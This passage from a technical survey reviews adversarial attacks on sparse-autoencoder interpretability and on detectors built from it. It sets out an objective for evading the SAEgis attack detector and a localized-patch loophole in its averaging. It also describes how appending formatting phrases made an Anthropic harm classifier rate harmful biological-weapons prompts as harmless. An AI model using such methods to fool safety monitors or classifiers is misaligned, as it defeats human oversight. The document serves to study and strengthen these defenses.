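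SAEgis has a milder version of the same problem. In its worst three-layer result, also from medical to natural images, it caught every attacked image, but only 82% of its alarms were correct, so it flagged about 22 of the 100 clean images, far above the intended 2%. A defender could probably reduce these false alarms by setting the threshold on clean images of the kind the detector will be used on.

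A 2% false alarm rate is high where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is attacked and the detector catches 96% of the attacked images, 100,000 images will produce 96 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. The percentages in the table look much better because half the test images were attacked.

The result for different attacks depends on using several layers. The one-layer version, which reads the point where image information enters the language model, caught only 41% of the newer attacks. A version that reads the first layer of the image encoder caught about 90%. The SAEgis paper suggests that different attacks leave similar fine textures, which early layers register, but shift the deeper layers in different ways. Consistent with this, SSA-CWA shares many attack-related latents with the newer methods at the first layer and fewer at deeper ones.

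However, the team chose the three layers after testing nine locations with FOA-Attack, one of the two attacks it later treated as new. M-Attack and FOA-Attack also activate nearly the same latents at the first layer, so testing both provides little more evidence than testing one. A stricter test would choose the layers first and then try an unrelated attack.

The SAE's reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and attacked images, so it was no use for detecting attacks. The activation's position in the dictionary, however, was informative.

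### One latent that tracks an attack on robots

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found attack-related latents in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The attacker adds a conspicuous pattern, called an adversarial patch, to the camera image to disrupt the robot's movements. When the team switched the patch on and off during simulated tasks, the activations of several latents rose and fell with it, even though the SAE was trained only on clean runs.

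Their defense subtracts the contribution of one of these latents from the activation whenever a linear probe, rather than the latent itself, flags an attack. On a model called π0.5, the probe caught 82% to 85% of the attacked moments and raised false alarms on less than 1% of the others.

With no attack, π0.5 completed 54.4% of its tasks. This fell to 26.0% when the pattern appeared ten times per run, and the defense raised it to 32.4%. In the other three settings (fewer appearances, and both settings for a second model), the defense gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points, small enough to be due to chance in 500 runs. The latent is a good sign of the attack, but subtracting its contribution restores less than a quarter of the lost performance.

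Subtracting the latent's contribution all the time reduced success on clean runs from 54.4% to 35.2%. So the latent, or at least its direction, also contributes to the robot's normal behavior, and a label such as "adversarial pattern" would be misleading. Horiba and colleagues made one pattern for each model and left unseen attacks to future work, so the latent and the probe may respond to little beyond that pattern.

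### Why fragile latents can reveal an attack

Li and colleagues count a disturbed latent as a failure, whereas SAEgis uses disturbed latents to detect attacks. Both are reasonable. Suppose a latent labelled "bicycle" activates on most attacked images and on very few clean ones, whether or not they show a bicycle. Trusting the label would lead someone to infer bicycles that aren't in the images, but anyone who knows when the latent activates could still use it as evidence of an attack.

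But fragility alone does not make a latent useful for detection, because a detector has no original image to compare with the one it receives and so cannot measure change. It needs latents that attacked images often activate and clean images rarely do. No such latents would exist if every attack disturbed a different random set. In SAEgis, many of the 256 chosen latents were the same for all three image collections, although Rajaram and colleagues' results might suggest that the disturbances are random. Performance became stable only with at least 128 latents, which suggests that each one is weak evidence alone.

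The latents also have to stay inactive when an image has only harmless distortions. The SAEgis tests compare clean images with attacked ones, so they don't measure how often the detector would flag a photograph with heavy compression or camera noise. False alarms are a particular concern at the first layer, where the detector seems to rely on fine texture. Adding images with compression and random noise to the test set would be an easy way to check.

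A correct alarm warns the user not to rely on the other labels for that image, but the user still doesn't know what the latents would have been without the attack.

### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attacks on SAEgis tried to avoid it. An attacker who knew the model, the SAE and the chosen latents could add a penalty to the search:

minimize A(x′) + γ · max(0, N(x′) − τ) over x′, with no pixel changed by more than ε

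Here A is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, N is the detector's average count, τ is its threshold, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Like the on-or-off measure in the word-swap attacks, N needs a smooth substitute, such as how far each watched latent's score exceeds the level needed to activate it. The attack can change the other latents freely, and the 256 watched ones can still activate as long as the average stays below τ.

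Evidence from a different kind of detector suggests that such attacks could work. *SpaNN* (2025) introduces a detector of adversarial patches and tests it against an attacker who optimizes patches both to cause a wrong answer and to evade detection. The patches were optimized only against SpaNN but also got past other detectors. For two of these, detection rates were well below those their developers had reported for attackers who knew about the defense. Keeping the list of watched latents secret may therefore give limited protection.

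Some attacks might evade SAEgis without any such search, because it averages over all image tokens. Activating ten extra watched latents on every token raises the average by 10, but activating them on only 5% of the tokens, as an adversarial patch in one corner could, raises it by just 0.5. Using the highest count in any region as a second alarm would address this case but cause more false alarms.

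Cui and colleagues changed a language model's behavior while holding a chosen set of latents nearly fixed, which makes evasion more plausible. But they added vectors directly to the activations, whereas an attacker with an image can produce only the activations that small pixel changes allow. A penalty on 256 latents at three layers may rule out many of the changes that would otherwise fool the model. To measure this protection, one could run the penalized search with a range of values for γ and report how often the attack both changes the answer and avoids the alarm. If evasion requires a much larger ε, the detector is useful even though it can be evaded.

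## Attacks built from interpretable features

The attacks so far make an interpretation wrong, but an analyst can also use a correct interpretation to attack the model. The analyst finds which features push the output toward some answer, then builds an input that contains them. If a classifier of skin photographs treats a reddish tint as a sign of harmless skin, adding red to a photograph of a melanoma may make the classifier miss it. A latent for redness should still activate on the altered photograph, and its label is still accurate, because the photograph really is redder.

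### Words written on pictures

CLIP learns from pictures paired with text, and some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to words associated with it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) used this to mislead the model with text alone. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The text "$$$" made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*.

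Goh and colleagues measured how often such typographic attacks succeed by printing a short text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target became the most likely class.

| Target class | Text | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Reading neurons | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Trying class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
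| Siamese cat | meow | Reading neurons | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | Reading neurons | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Only some of these attacks support the interpretation of the neurons. "Shark" came from a brute-force search through the names of ImageNet classes, and someone could guess "trash" just from knowing that CLIP can read text in images. The dollar signs are better evidence, although they had the lowest success rate. They are not a class name, and an unrelated disturbance would rarely make the model choose "piggy bank" from 1,000 possible classes.

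### Patches that people can describe

Most adversarial patches look like noise, so they give an analyst nothing to put into words. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made patches with recognizable content by adjusting the internal values of an image generator instead of the pixels. Their search looks for the adjustment δ that minimizes the average of

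L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R

over many photographs x, transformations t and positions l. A inserts the generated patch into the photograph, C is the classifier, and L is low when C gives the target class y. R penalizes fine-grained patterns, and optional terms in it favor patches that look realistic but do not resemble the target.

When the team searched for patches that make a ResNet-50 classifier mistake bees for flies, the patches it found contained colored balls. This suggested that the classifier associates a bee plus colored balls with a fly. But a patch might work because of some subtle pattern that people overlook. To test this, the team pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. The search had never adjusted the traffic light's pixels, so a hidden pattern in the generated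 patch can't explain the result.

It is less clear how often such predictions come true. For most of these copy-and-paste attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural images, and they show the six source pictures, out of 50, on which the attack worked best. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. A success rate over every image tried would test the interpretations more fairly.

### Using latents to counter written text

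If certain latents carry the influence of written text, setting them to zero should undo typographic attacks. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* tested this at the last layer of CLIP's image encoder.

1. Print misleading words on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, and keep each latent whose average activation is higher by more than 1 with the words than without them.
2. Add every latent whose dictionary direction has a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a latent from the first step.
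3. Set all of these latents to zero whenever the model classifies a picture.

The procedure selected 495 of 49,152 latents, about 1%. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text encoder. The columns are three public datasets of images with misleading text.

| Defense | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
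|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Latents set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. The defense alone beats Defense-Prefix on only one collection, by one point, although the paper describes it as state of the art. The last collection is the only one where combining the two methods is clearly better than using either alone.

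The accuracy gains are stronger evidence about the latents than a loss would be, because removing 495 latents at random might well damage a model but would be very unlikely to raise its accuracy by 25 points. However, the gains are evidence about the group, not about any single latent's label. A cosine similarity of 0.2 is a loose criterion, so some of the 495 may represent other things.

The same paper compares latents with neurons on a different task. CLIP was least accurate at recognizing gender in one group of celebrity portraits, because it relied partly on blond hair. Suppressing latents for blondness raised accuracy on that group from 77.8% to as much as 81.1%, depending on the layer. Suppressing neurons chosen the same way raised it to 78.9% at most. The latents apparently isolated the misleading cue somewhat better than the neurons.

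### Images designed from a dictionary

A short search of preprints found no image attack optimized directly on SAE directions. Two papers come close. One uses latents and a simple edit, and the other uses complete generated images but relies on a dictionary of words instead of an SAE.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained SAEs on CLIP models and estimated how much each latent contributes to an output y. They multiply the latent's activation by the gradient of y with respect to it:

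R_j ≈ z_j · ∂y/∂z_j

This approximates how much y would fall if latent j were zero. With these scores, they found over 220 cases in which CLIP relies on something unexpected. For example, it confuses the two meanings of "crane", and words in pictures mislead it.

They then studied a linear classifier that detects melanoma from the activations of a medical version of CLIP. Two of the classifier's most influential latents responded to red or pink backgrounds, which counted as evidence against melanoma. When the team added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This is what one would expect if redness pushes the classifier toward "not melanoma", since general damage to the images would probably have lowered both figures.

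Dreyer and colleagues also used the latent to repair the classifier. They added random amounts of the redness direction to activations and retrained the classifier on them, so that redness no longer helped predict the diagnosis. Adding red then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) built whole images from sparse descriptions of neurons. They estimated the direction in which each neuron moves CLIP's output through the later attention layers, then rewrote that direction as a sparse sum of the text vectors of common words. One neuron's description includes both "yacht" and "cabriolet". If neurons mix concepts in this way, an image containing one concept may push CLIP toward the other.

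To make CLIP mistake one class for another, they take v, the difference between the two classes' text vectors, and give each word j the score

w_j = Σ_n γ_{j,n} (v · r_n)

where γ_{j,n} is the word's weight in neuron n's description and the sum runs over the 100 neurons most closely aligned with v. A language model writes scenes that combine the true class with high-scoring words, and an image generator draws them. The researchers removed pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one.

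An average of 22.7 of every 100 dog pictures led CLIP to choose "deer" over "dog". The average was 3.3 when the words were those closest to v, chosen without analyzing neurons. In the other four tasks, CLIP misclassified 5.3 to 8.0 pictures per 100 with the neuron-based method. In one of these tasks, birds mistaken for frogs, the simpler method reached 5.0, and the difference between the methods was within the variation between runs. The neuron descriptions therefore helped to predict errors, though most of the predicted errors did not occur.

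Gandelsman and colleagues propose using attack success to evaluate interpretability methods, since a better understanding should lead to better attacks. This works best when the rest of the procedure stays the same. A low success rate does not mean that a neuron's description is wrong, because the language model can leave out a word, the image generator can fail to draw it, or other neurons can counteract the described neuron.

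### A shortcut in a harm classifier

The closest counterpart for language models is *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 note from Anthropic. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. One classifier used SAE latents directly as input, and another used raw activations from the same layer.

Classifiers trained on SAE latents and on raw activations were about equally accurate in many tests. The latent-based classifier did better on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. The team still considers raw activations a strong baseline. A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error performed about as well, perhaps because the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak and leaves traces of them in the error.

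The advantage of latents is that an analyst can see which ones a classifier relies on. One latent with a large weight toward "harmless" activated on instructions for formatting academic texts. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts, mostly harmless ones. Formatting has nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous, so the classifier had learned a spurious correlation in its training data.

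The team compiled three phrases from examples that strongly activate this latent. They appended each phrase to 300 harmful prompts from the training data, for 900 cases in total. Both classifiers had rated the original prompts as very likely harmful, but they rated almost all of the altered ones as harmless.

For comparison, the team compiled three phrases from examples that activate the entries of the raw activation with the largest weights. With these phrases, both classifiers still rated the vast majority of the prompts as harmful.

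The latent-based classifier's failure is unsurprising because its score is a weighted sum of latents, b + Σ_j w_j z_j, which a logistic function turns into a probability. Suppose a harmful prompt has a score of 3, or a 95% probability of being harmful. If the formatting latent has a weight of −2 and an added phrase activates it at strength 4, the score drops to −5 and the probability to 0.7%. The raw-activation classifier does not use the SAE, so this arithmetic doesn't imply that it will fail too. Its failure is more informative because it shows that both classifiers share the weakness found through the latent.

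The attack also does not require any latent to be wrong. In a GPT-style language model, text added at the end does not affect activations at earlier tokens, so any latents that represent the dangerous request stay as active there as before. The version of the classifier that takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt would still receive all the evidence of harm, but the formatting latent could outweigh it. A developer could try to fix this without changing the dictionary, by adding formatting instructions to harmful training prompts too.

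The advantage over raw activations is less certain than the difference in success suggests. The phrases derived from the latent are on average more than twice as long as the comparison phrases, and a longer addition may disturb a classifier more regardless of its content. Phrases of equal length that don't activate the latent would be a useful control. A single entry of the raw activation is also a poor guide to a classifier that combines thousands of them. A stronger baseline would use phrases from the training prompts that the full raw-activation classifier rates as most harmless.

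Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The attack involves one latent and classifiers trained on synthetic data. Removing the latent and retraining made the classifier worse on several synthetic datasets but made no difference on a set labelled "human", so this shortcut may matter less for prompts people write.

### Attack success as validation

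A label is a hypothesis about what activates a latent, and the usual scoring procedure tests it on ordinary text. These attacks also test whether the concept affects an output. The analyst predicts how adding the concept will change a classifier's answer, then adds it and checks. A correct prediction is evidence for the dictionary and against the classifier, and the evidence is stronger when the result would otherwise have been unlikely. By that standard, the melanoma result and the failure of the raw-activation classifier are good evidence.

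To learn how reliable a dictionary's labels are in general, researchers would have to test many latents and report the failed predictions too. Software can make this easier. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows, for each latent, how a classifier's predicted probabilities vary with the latent's activation and which errors the classifier makes on texts that activate it. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the latent.

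A latent that passes such a test may still not be robust, because the analyst's test phrases contain the concept, while a token search looks for inputs that don't. The formatting latent activates on formatting instructions, for example, but a search might also find an unrelated word that activates it, as Li and colleagues did for other latents.

Trying both on the formatting latent would also help locate the cause of a spurious activation. Suppose a search finds an unrelated word that activates the latent and makes the latent-based classifier rate a harmful prompt as harmless. If the raw-activation classifier's output changes too, the word has probably moved the activation much as real formatting instructions do. If only the latent-based classifier's output changes, the encoder is the more likely cause.

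## Counterexamples to verbal explanations of latents

Labeling a latent "musical instruments" implies that it activates on texts about instruments and on no others. A single text can refute either claim. Researchers have found such counterexamples in ordinary corpora or had language models write them. Neither method needs gradients, unlike a token search.

### How labels are scored

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for explaining neurons that SAE researchers later adopted. A language model writes an explanation from passages that activate the neuron, and a second step tests how well the explanation predicts activations on other passages.

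This test has three common versions. In simulation, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes it, the scorer predicts the activation at every token on a scale from 1 to 10, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the scorer judges only whether a passage activates the latent at all, as in SAEBench's test with fourteen passages. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they are, in the wording of *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), instances of the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found fuzzing and detection at least five times cheaper than simulation. Fuzzing also had the highest rank correlation with human scores, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

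Simulation, detection and fuzzing can all miss the same errors, because they depend on which passages are tested. Fuzzing uses only passages that activate the latent, so it can't reveal a text that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent anywhere in it. Simulation and detection usually add random passages, but few of these relate to the label.

### Precision and recall

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measure the two kinds of error separately. They treat a label as a prediction of when a neuron activates:

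precision = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron / texts that fit the label

recall = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron / texts that activate the neuron

Low precision means that the neuron is often silent when the concept is present, and low recall means that it often activates when the concept is absent. (Someone who treats the neuron as a detector of the concept would swap the two names.)

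Suppose a corpus has 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 mention a musical instrument. A latent activates on 200 of these, all from concert reviews. It also activates, at a tenth of the strength, on 100 concert reviews that mention no instrument. The most active passages mention violins, flutes and cellos, so the language model labels the latent "musical instruments", which fits all of those passages. But as a predictor of where the latent activates, the label has a precision of 20%, because the latent activates on only 200 of the 1,000 passages that mention an instrument. Its recall is 67%, because 200 of the 300 passages that activate the latent mention one.

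SAEBench's test would probably not reveal this mismatch, even though the latent stays inactive on four out of five texts that fit the label. Each of the test's ten random passages has a 0.8% chance of mentioning an instrument without activating the latent, and a 0.1% chance of being a review that activates it without mentioning one. There is a 91% chance that none of the ten is either kind of passage. The two passages that activate the latent most strongly fit the label, and each of the two activity-weighted passages has about a 95% chance of fitting it. A scorer that applies the label without error would therefore get all fourteen passages right about 83% of the time.

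Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If a small fraction n of passages contain "2001", the chance that five random passages include one is only about 5n. Their remedy is to deliberately collect texts that fit the label.

### Counterexamples for neurons

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already shown that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest a clear but wrong explanation. They studied BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, as in "On 15 September 1940", and in novels they described people pulling things out of coats and briefcases. A label based on only one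 of these collections would have been convincing but failed on the other two.

The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how a set was chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. A coherent set of top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the random-direction result partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, which is why the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

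Unlike these neurons, SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so comparing them with a random direction may be less informative. The advice to check a label on several datasets still applies, because the usual pipeline generates and scores labels on the same kind of web text.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the original procedure. Only 0.6% of the model's neurons score that high. To test whether each neuron activates on text that fits its explanation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and put each in a sentence. To find activations that the explanation misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fits. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. For instance, a neuron labeled "color-related words" activated on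 violet and pink but not on magenta, and it also activated on a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery.

Among these 300 neurons, a measure that combines precision and recall had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. This shows that a score above 0.8 doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. The original score may still be useful, since all 300 neurons had high scores and a narrow range hides most correlations. The precision figure also depends on GPT-3.5's word lists, which give a rare word like "magenta" as much weight as a common one. Precision could be higher on ordinary text, where common words dominate.

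### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

Several teams have reported SAE latents that represent reasoning. They typically look for latents that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but such solutions also have a distinctive style, with many phrases like "first, I need to". To find out what these latents respond to, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to refute the label "reasoning" with two kinds of test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

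They first ranked latents by how much their activations differed between reasoning text and ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each latent, they found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They then inserted these tokens into 64-token web passages, usually three at a time, and measured how much the latent's activation rose in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

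The main experiments cover 14 combinations, or 1,400 candidates. About 44% rose by at least 0.8, which counts as a large effect, another 30% rose by between 0.2 and 0.8, and 26% hardly changed. The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% is the share of candidates that rose by at least 0.2 in these 14 combinations. In two tests on older Gemma 2 models, that share fell to 43%, and at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect.

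This is good evidence that many of the candidates respond to particular words, but the baseline passages had nothing inserted. Inserting three unrelated tokens in the same places would show how much of the rise in activation comes from disturbing the text. The candidates were also poor detectors of reasoning. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, their average activation was 417 on web text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text.

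The second test was for candidates that inserted tokens had hardly affected. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, read each latent's top tokens and examples and proposed what the latent detects. It then wrote two kinds of text, five of each per round:

- passages without reasoning that match the proposed pattern, which counted if they activated the latent at more than half of its highest activation on reasoning text
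- paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the latent, which counted if its activation stayed below 5% of that highest value.

The search ended once three of each had succeeded, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified all 248 latents tested as not representing reasoning, with high confidence for 236. It also classified all 117 latents from three older models this way.

One latent had activated on a step-by-step solution in which Jane has seven stickers and gives four away. It also activated on "To support the developers effectively, I first comprehensively stocked the break room", but it did not activate on a paraphrase of the solution that subtracts 4 from 7 in plain, impersonal sentences. Gemini's resulting explanation was that the latent detects a first-person style with words like "effectively" and "first".

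Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. One "paraphrase" for the same latent lists uses of machine learning in healthcare. It reads like a finished answer with the reasoning removed, so the latent's failure to activate may be consistent with the explanation. Some of the passages that are supposed to contain no reasoning describe someone planning how to review a novel, which arguably involves reasoning. Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, so human judges who did not know which texts had activated the latent would be a useful check.

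A count of zero out of 248 also doesn't measure how often a label fails. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind, so a label that fails on only 6% of the texts tried would be expected to produce three failures. But of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed at most two. For these, at least three of the ten or fewer texts of each kind must have succeeded, so counterexamples were easy to write once Gemini had guessed the pattern.

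### Why a sparse code may favor style

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty itself makes an SAE more likely to represent a recurring cue than the reasoning that comes with it. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as the word "wait", and g varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. All directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains every one of them. Sparse coding with penalty λ then sets every coefficient of size λ/2 or less to zero and shrinks the others by λ/2.

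Suppose a and b are both 1, k − 1 is 100 and λ is 0.6. The cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The rest of the activation is about as long in total, but its coefficients are typically 0.1, and nearly all of them become zero. By the bound Ma and colleagues prove, less than 0.3% of this part's squared length remains on average. The SAE therefore has a latent for "wait" that separates reasoning from other text, but the code contains almost nothing else about the reasoning.

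The argument depends on reasoning being spread evenly over many directions. If some kinds of reasoning have a few strong directions of their own, a sparse code could keep those too. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation and do not claim that SAEs can't represent reasoning. They test single latents, so reasoning could still be readable from many latents together.

### Texts that resemble a latent's own examples

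When a latent does not activate on a text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the latent misses texts it should detect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for the second problem without a label. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 short passages that activate a latent and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

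In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were good imitations, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the latent's examples, versus 83% of the passages that did activate it.

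About 6% of the well-labelled latents fail to activate on at least half of the texts that closely resemble their own examples. The true share may be higher, because the test leaves out rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs.

When the researchers also gave GPT-4.1-mini the latent's automatic label in early trials, the new passages activated the latent less often. They suspect that the labels were sometimes too general. For example, a model imitating only the examples for the concert review latent would write concert reviews, which would activate it, but the label "musical instruments" might lead the model to write about guitar lessons instead.

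### A wrong label or an unstable latent

A fluent counterexample usually suggests a better label. The sentence about the break room is a counterexample to "reasoning", but it fits "first-person accounts of a procedure", which also predicts other texts that should activate the latent. Changing the label is easy, and the latent may still be useful under its new name.

Counterexamples that use nonsense tokens show that the latent is unstable, which a new label can't fix. When Li and colleagues replaced "several" with "Mesozoic", a latent for words like "hurled" switched off at "hurled". Adding "unless the word Mesozoic comes earlier" to the label would not predict which other words have the same effect, and the original label may still be as accurate as before on ordinary text. The instability matters much more to someone who uses the latent to monitor hostile users than to someone who studies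 ordinary text.

The style of a counterexample doesn't always show whether the label is wrong, because a fluent paraphrase can stop a latent from activating if the latent was already close to its cutoff. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, ordinary paraphrases failed to activate rare latents for Gemma 2 9B about a third of the time, and some of the paraphrases in the reasoning study may have failed for the same reason. The passages that did activate the latents are better evidence of wrong labels, since they share one style and produce strong activations.

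One way to tell a wrong label from an unstable latent is to revise the label after the first few counterexamples and test it on new texts. The old label was wrong if the revised one predicts the latent's activations on those texts. If each new counterexample needs its own exception, the latent is probably unstable.

### Absorption

Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, makes the general latent's label fail consistently. SAE training encourages this. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE could use one latent for each direction, with a total strength of 2. But if the latent for "short" points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a strength of 1.41. This code is sparser and the reconstruction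 is just as good, so training favors a dictionary in which the latent for "starts with S" is silent on "short".

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in latents for the first letters of words, whose labels are easy to check against the text. It first looked for features that had split among several latents, because a latent that covers only part of a feature would otherwise seem to miss the rest. Adding a second latent made a classifier much more accurate for words starting with L, a sign of splitting, but made little difference for N. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This makes sense because a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and a stronger preference for sparsity increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent.

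Sensitivity follows the same trends. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, and it was higher in SAEs that allow more latents to be active. Absorption would produce both trends, but other causes could too. Some newer training methods try to prevent absorption.

An absorbed latent behaves consistently and can, strictly speaking, be labeled. It is never active on "short", so "starts with S, except for short" would be accurate. But the exceptions follow no rule that a person would guess, and a language model that is given only the most active passages has no examples of them. The information is still in the code, because the latent for "short" is active. When a general latent is inactive on a text that fits its label, it is worth checking whether a more specific latent is active instead, and whether the general latent is also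 inactive on the same words in other sentences.

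## Training dictionaries whose latents hold steady

A useful SAE needs latents that stay the same when an edit leaves their concepts unchanged and still respond when a concept appears or disappears. Latents may hold steady only because they respond less to everything, so reporting stability alone is not enough. In the extreme case, an encoder that returned the same code for every activation would withstand every attack, but its latents would be identical for a request about insider trading and a sports headline. Developers can try to improve stability by changing the encoder, the dictionary or the model.

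### Penalties on sensitivity

Raising the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE makes spurious activations harder to cause but suppression easier. An increase of 0.3 moves every inactive latent 0.3 further from activating and every active latent 0.3 closer to switching off. To reduce both errors, the encoder has to limit how far an attacker can move the scores.

Latent j's score before φ is linear in the activation h, so a change in h of length at most δ moves the score by at most δ‖w_j‖. Developers could therefore add a penalty on the length of the encoder rows, w_j, to the training loss. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) shows that such a penalty is closely related to training against an adversary. Principal component analysis summarizes data by projecting it onto a few learned directions. The paper trains a direction β against the worst shift of its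 output within a limit of the same form, ±δ‖β‖. This worst case has an exact formula, in which δ sets the strength of the regularization.

Training can lower the penalty without making the latents any steadier. If it halves w_j, b_j and θ_j and doubles latent j's dictionary direction, the penalty falls, but the latent switches at exactly the same activations as before. Fixing every dictionary direction at length one prevents this. Shorter rows then protect against small arbitrary movements of h but give up some protection against other features. For example, the directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6. The row (1, −0.75) reads feature 1 at full strength and has no response to feature 2, and its length is 1.25. The shortest row that reads feature 1 at full strength is v₁, with length 1, but it picks up 60% of feature 2 as interference.

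### Training on attacked inputs

Instead of penalizing sensitivity in general, developers can search for damaging inputs during training and teach the encoder to handle them. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) does this with a method called FARE for the encoders of world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change:

minimize over E the average over x of max ‖E(x′) − E_orig(x)‖²

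Here E_orig is a frozen copy of the original encoder, and the maximum covers every permitted alteration x′ of the input x. The search finds the alteration that moves the encoder's output furthest from E_orig(x), and training reduces that distance. A constant encoder would do badly because E_orig gives different outputs for different inputs.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) adversarially trains networks that compress and rebuild images, with a similar penalty for departing from the original latent space. It reports better image quality and greater robustness.

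*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) studies the closest tested parallel to an SAE. A discrete image tokenizer computes a series of vectors from an image and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The tokenizer TiTok, for example, represents each image with 128 codes chosen from 8,192. A tiny change can switch a vector near the border between two entries from one to the other, much as it can turn a latent near its threshold on or off.

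The team perturbed 500 ImageNet pictures to push these vectors as far as possible from their original positions, then counted how many codes changed. They also checked whether the attack fooled FuseLIP, a model that receives pictures only as TiTok codes. Even when it didn't fool FuseLIP, the attack changed an average of 77 to 126 of the 128 codes from ordinary tokenizers, depending on tokenizer and perturbation size. Nearly all the codes can therefore change while the model's answer stays the same, much as latents can change without the model's output changing.

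Bhagwatkar and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders with FARE's objective and left the codebook unchanged. The average number of changed codes fell to 0.0 in every setting except one, the larger tokenizer trained on the weakest attacks. At the larger of the two test perturbations, failed attacks on that tokenizer still changed 18 codes, and successful attacks changed 105.

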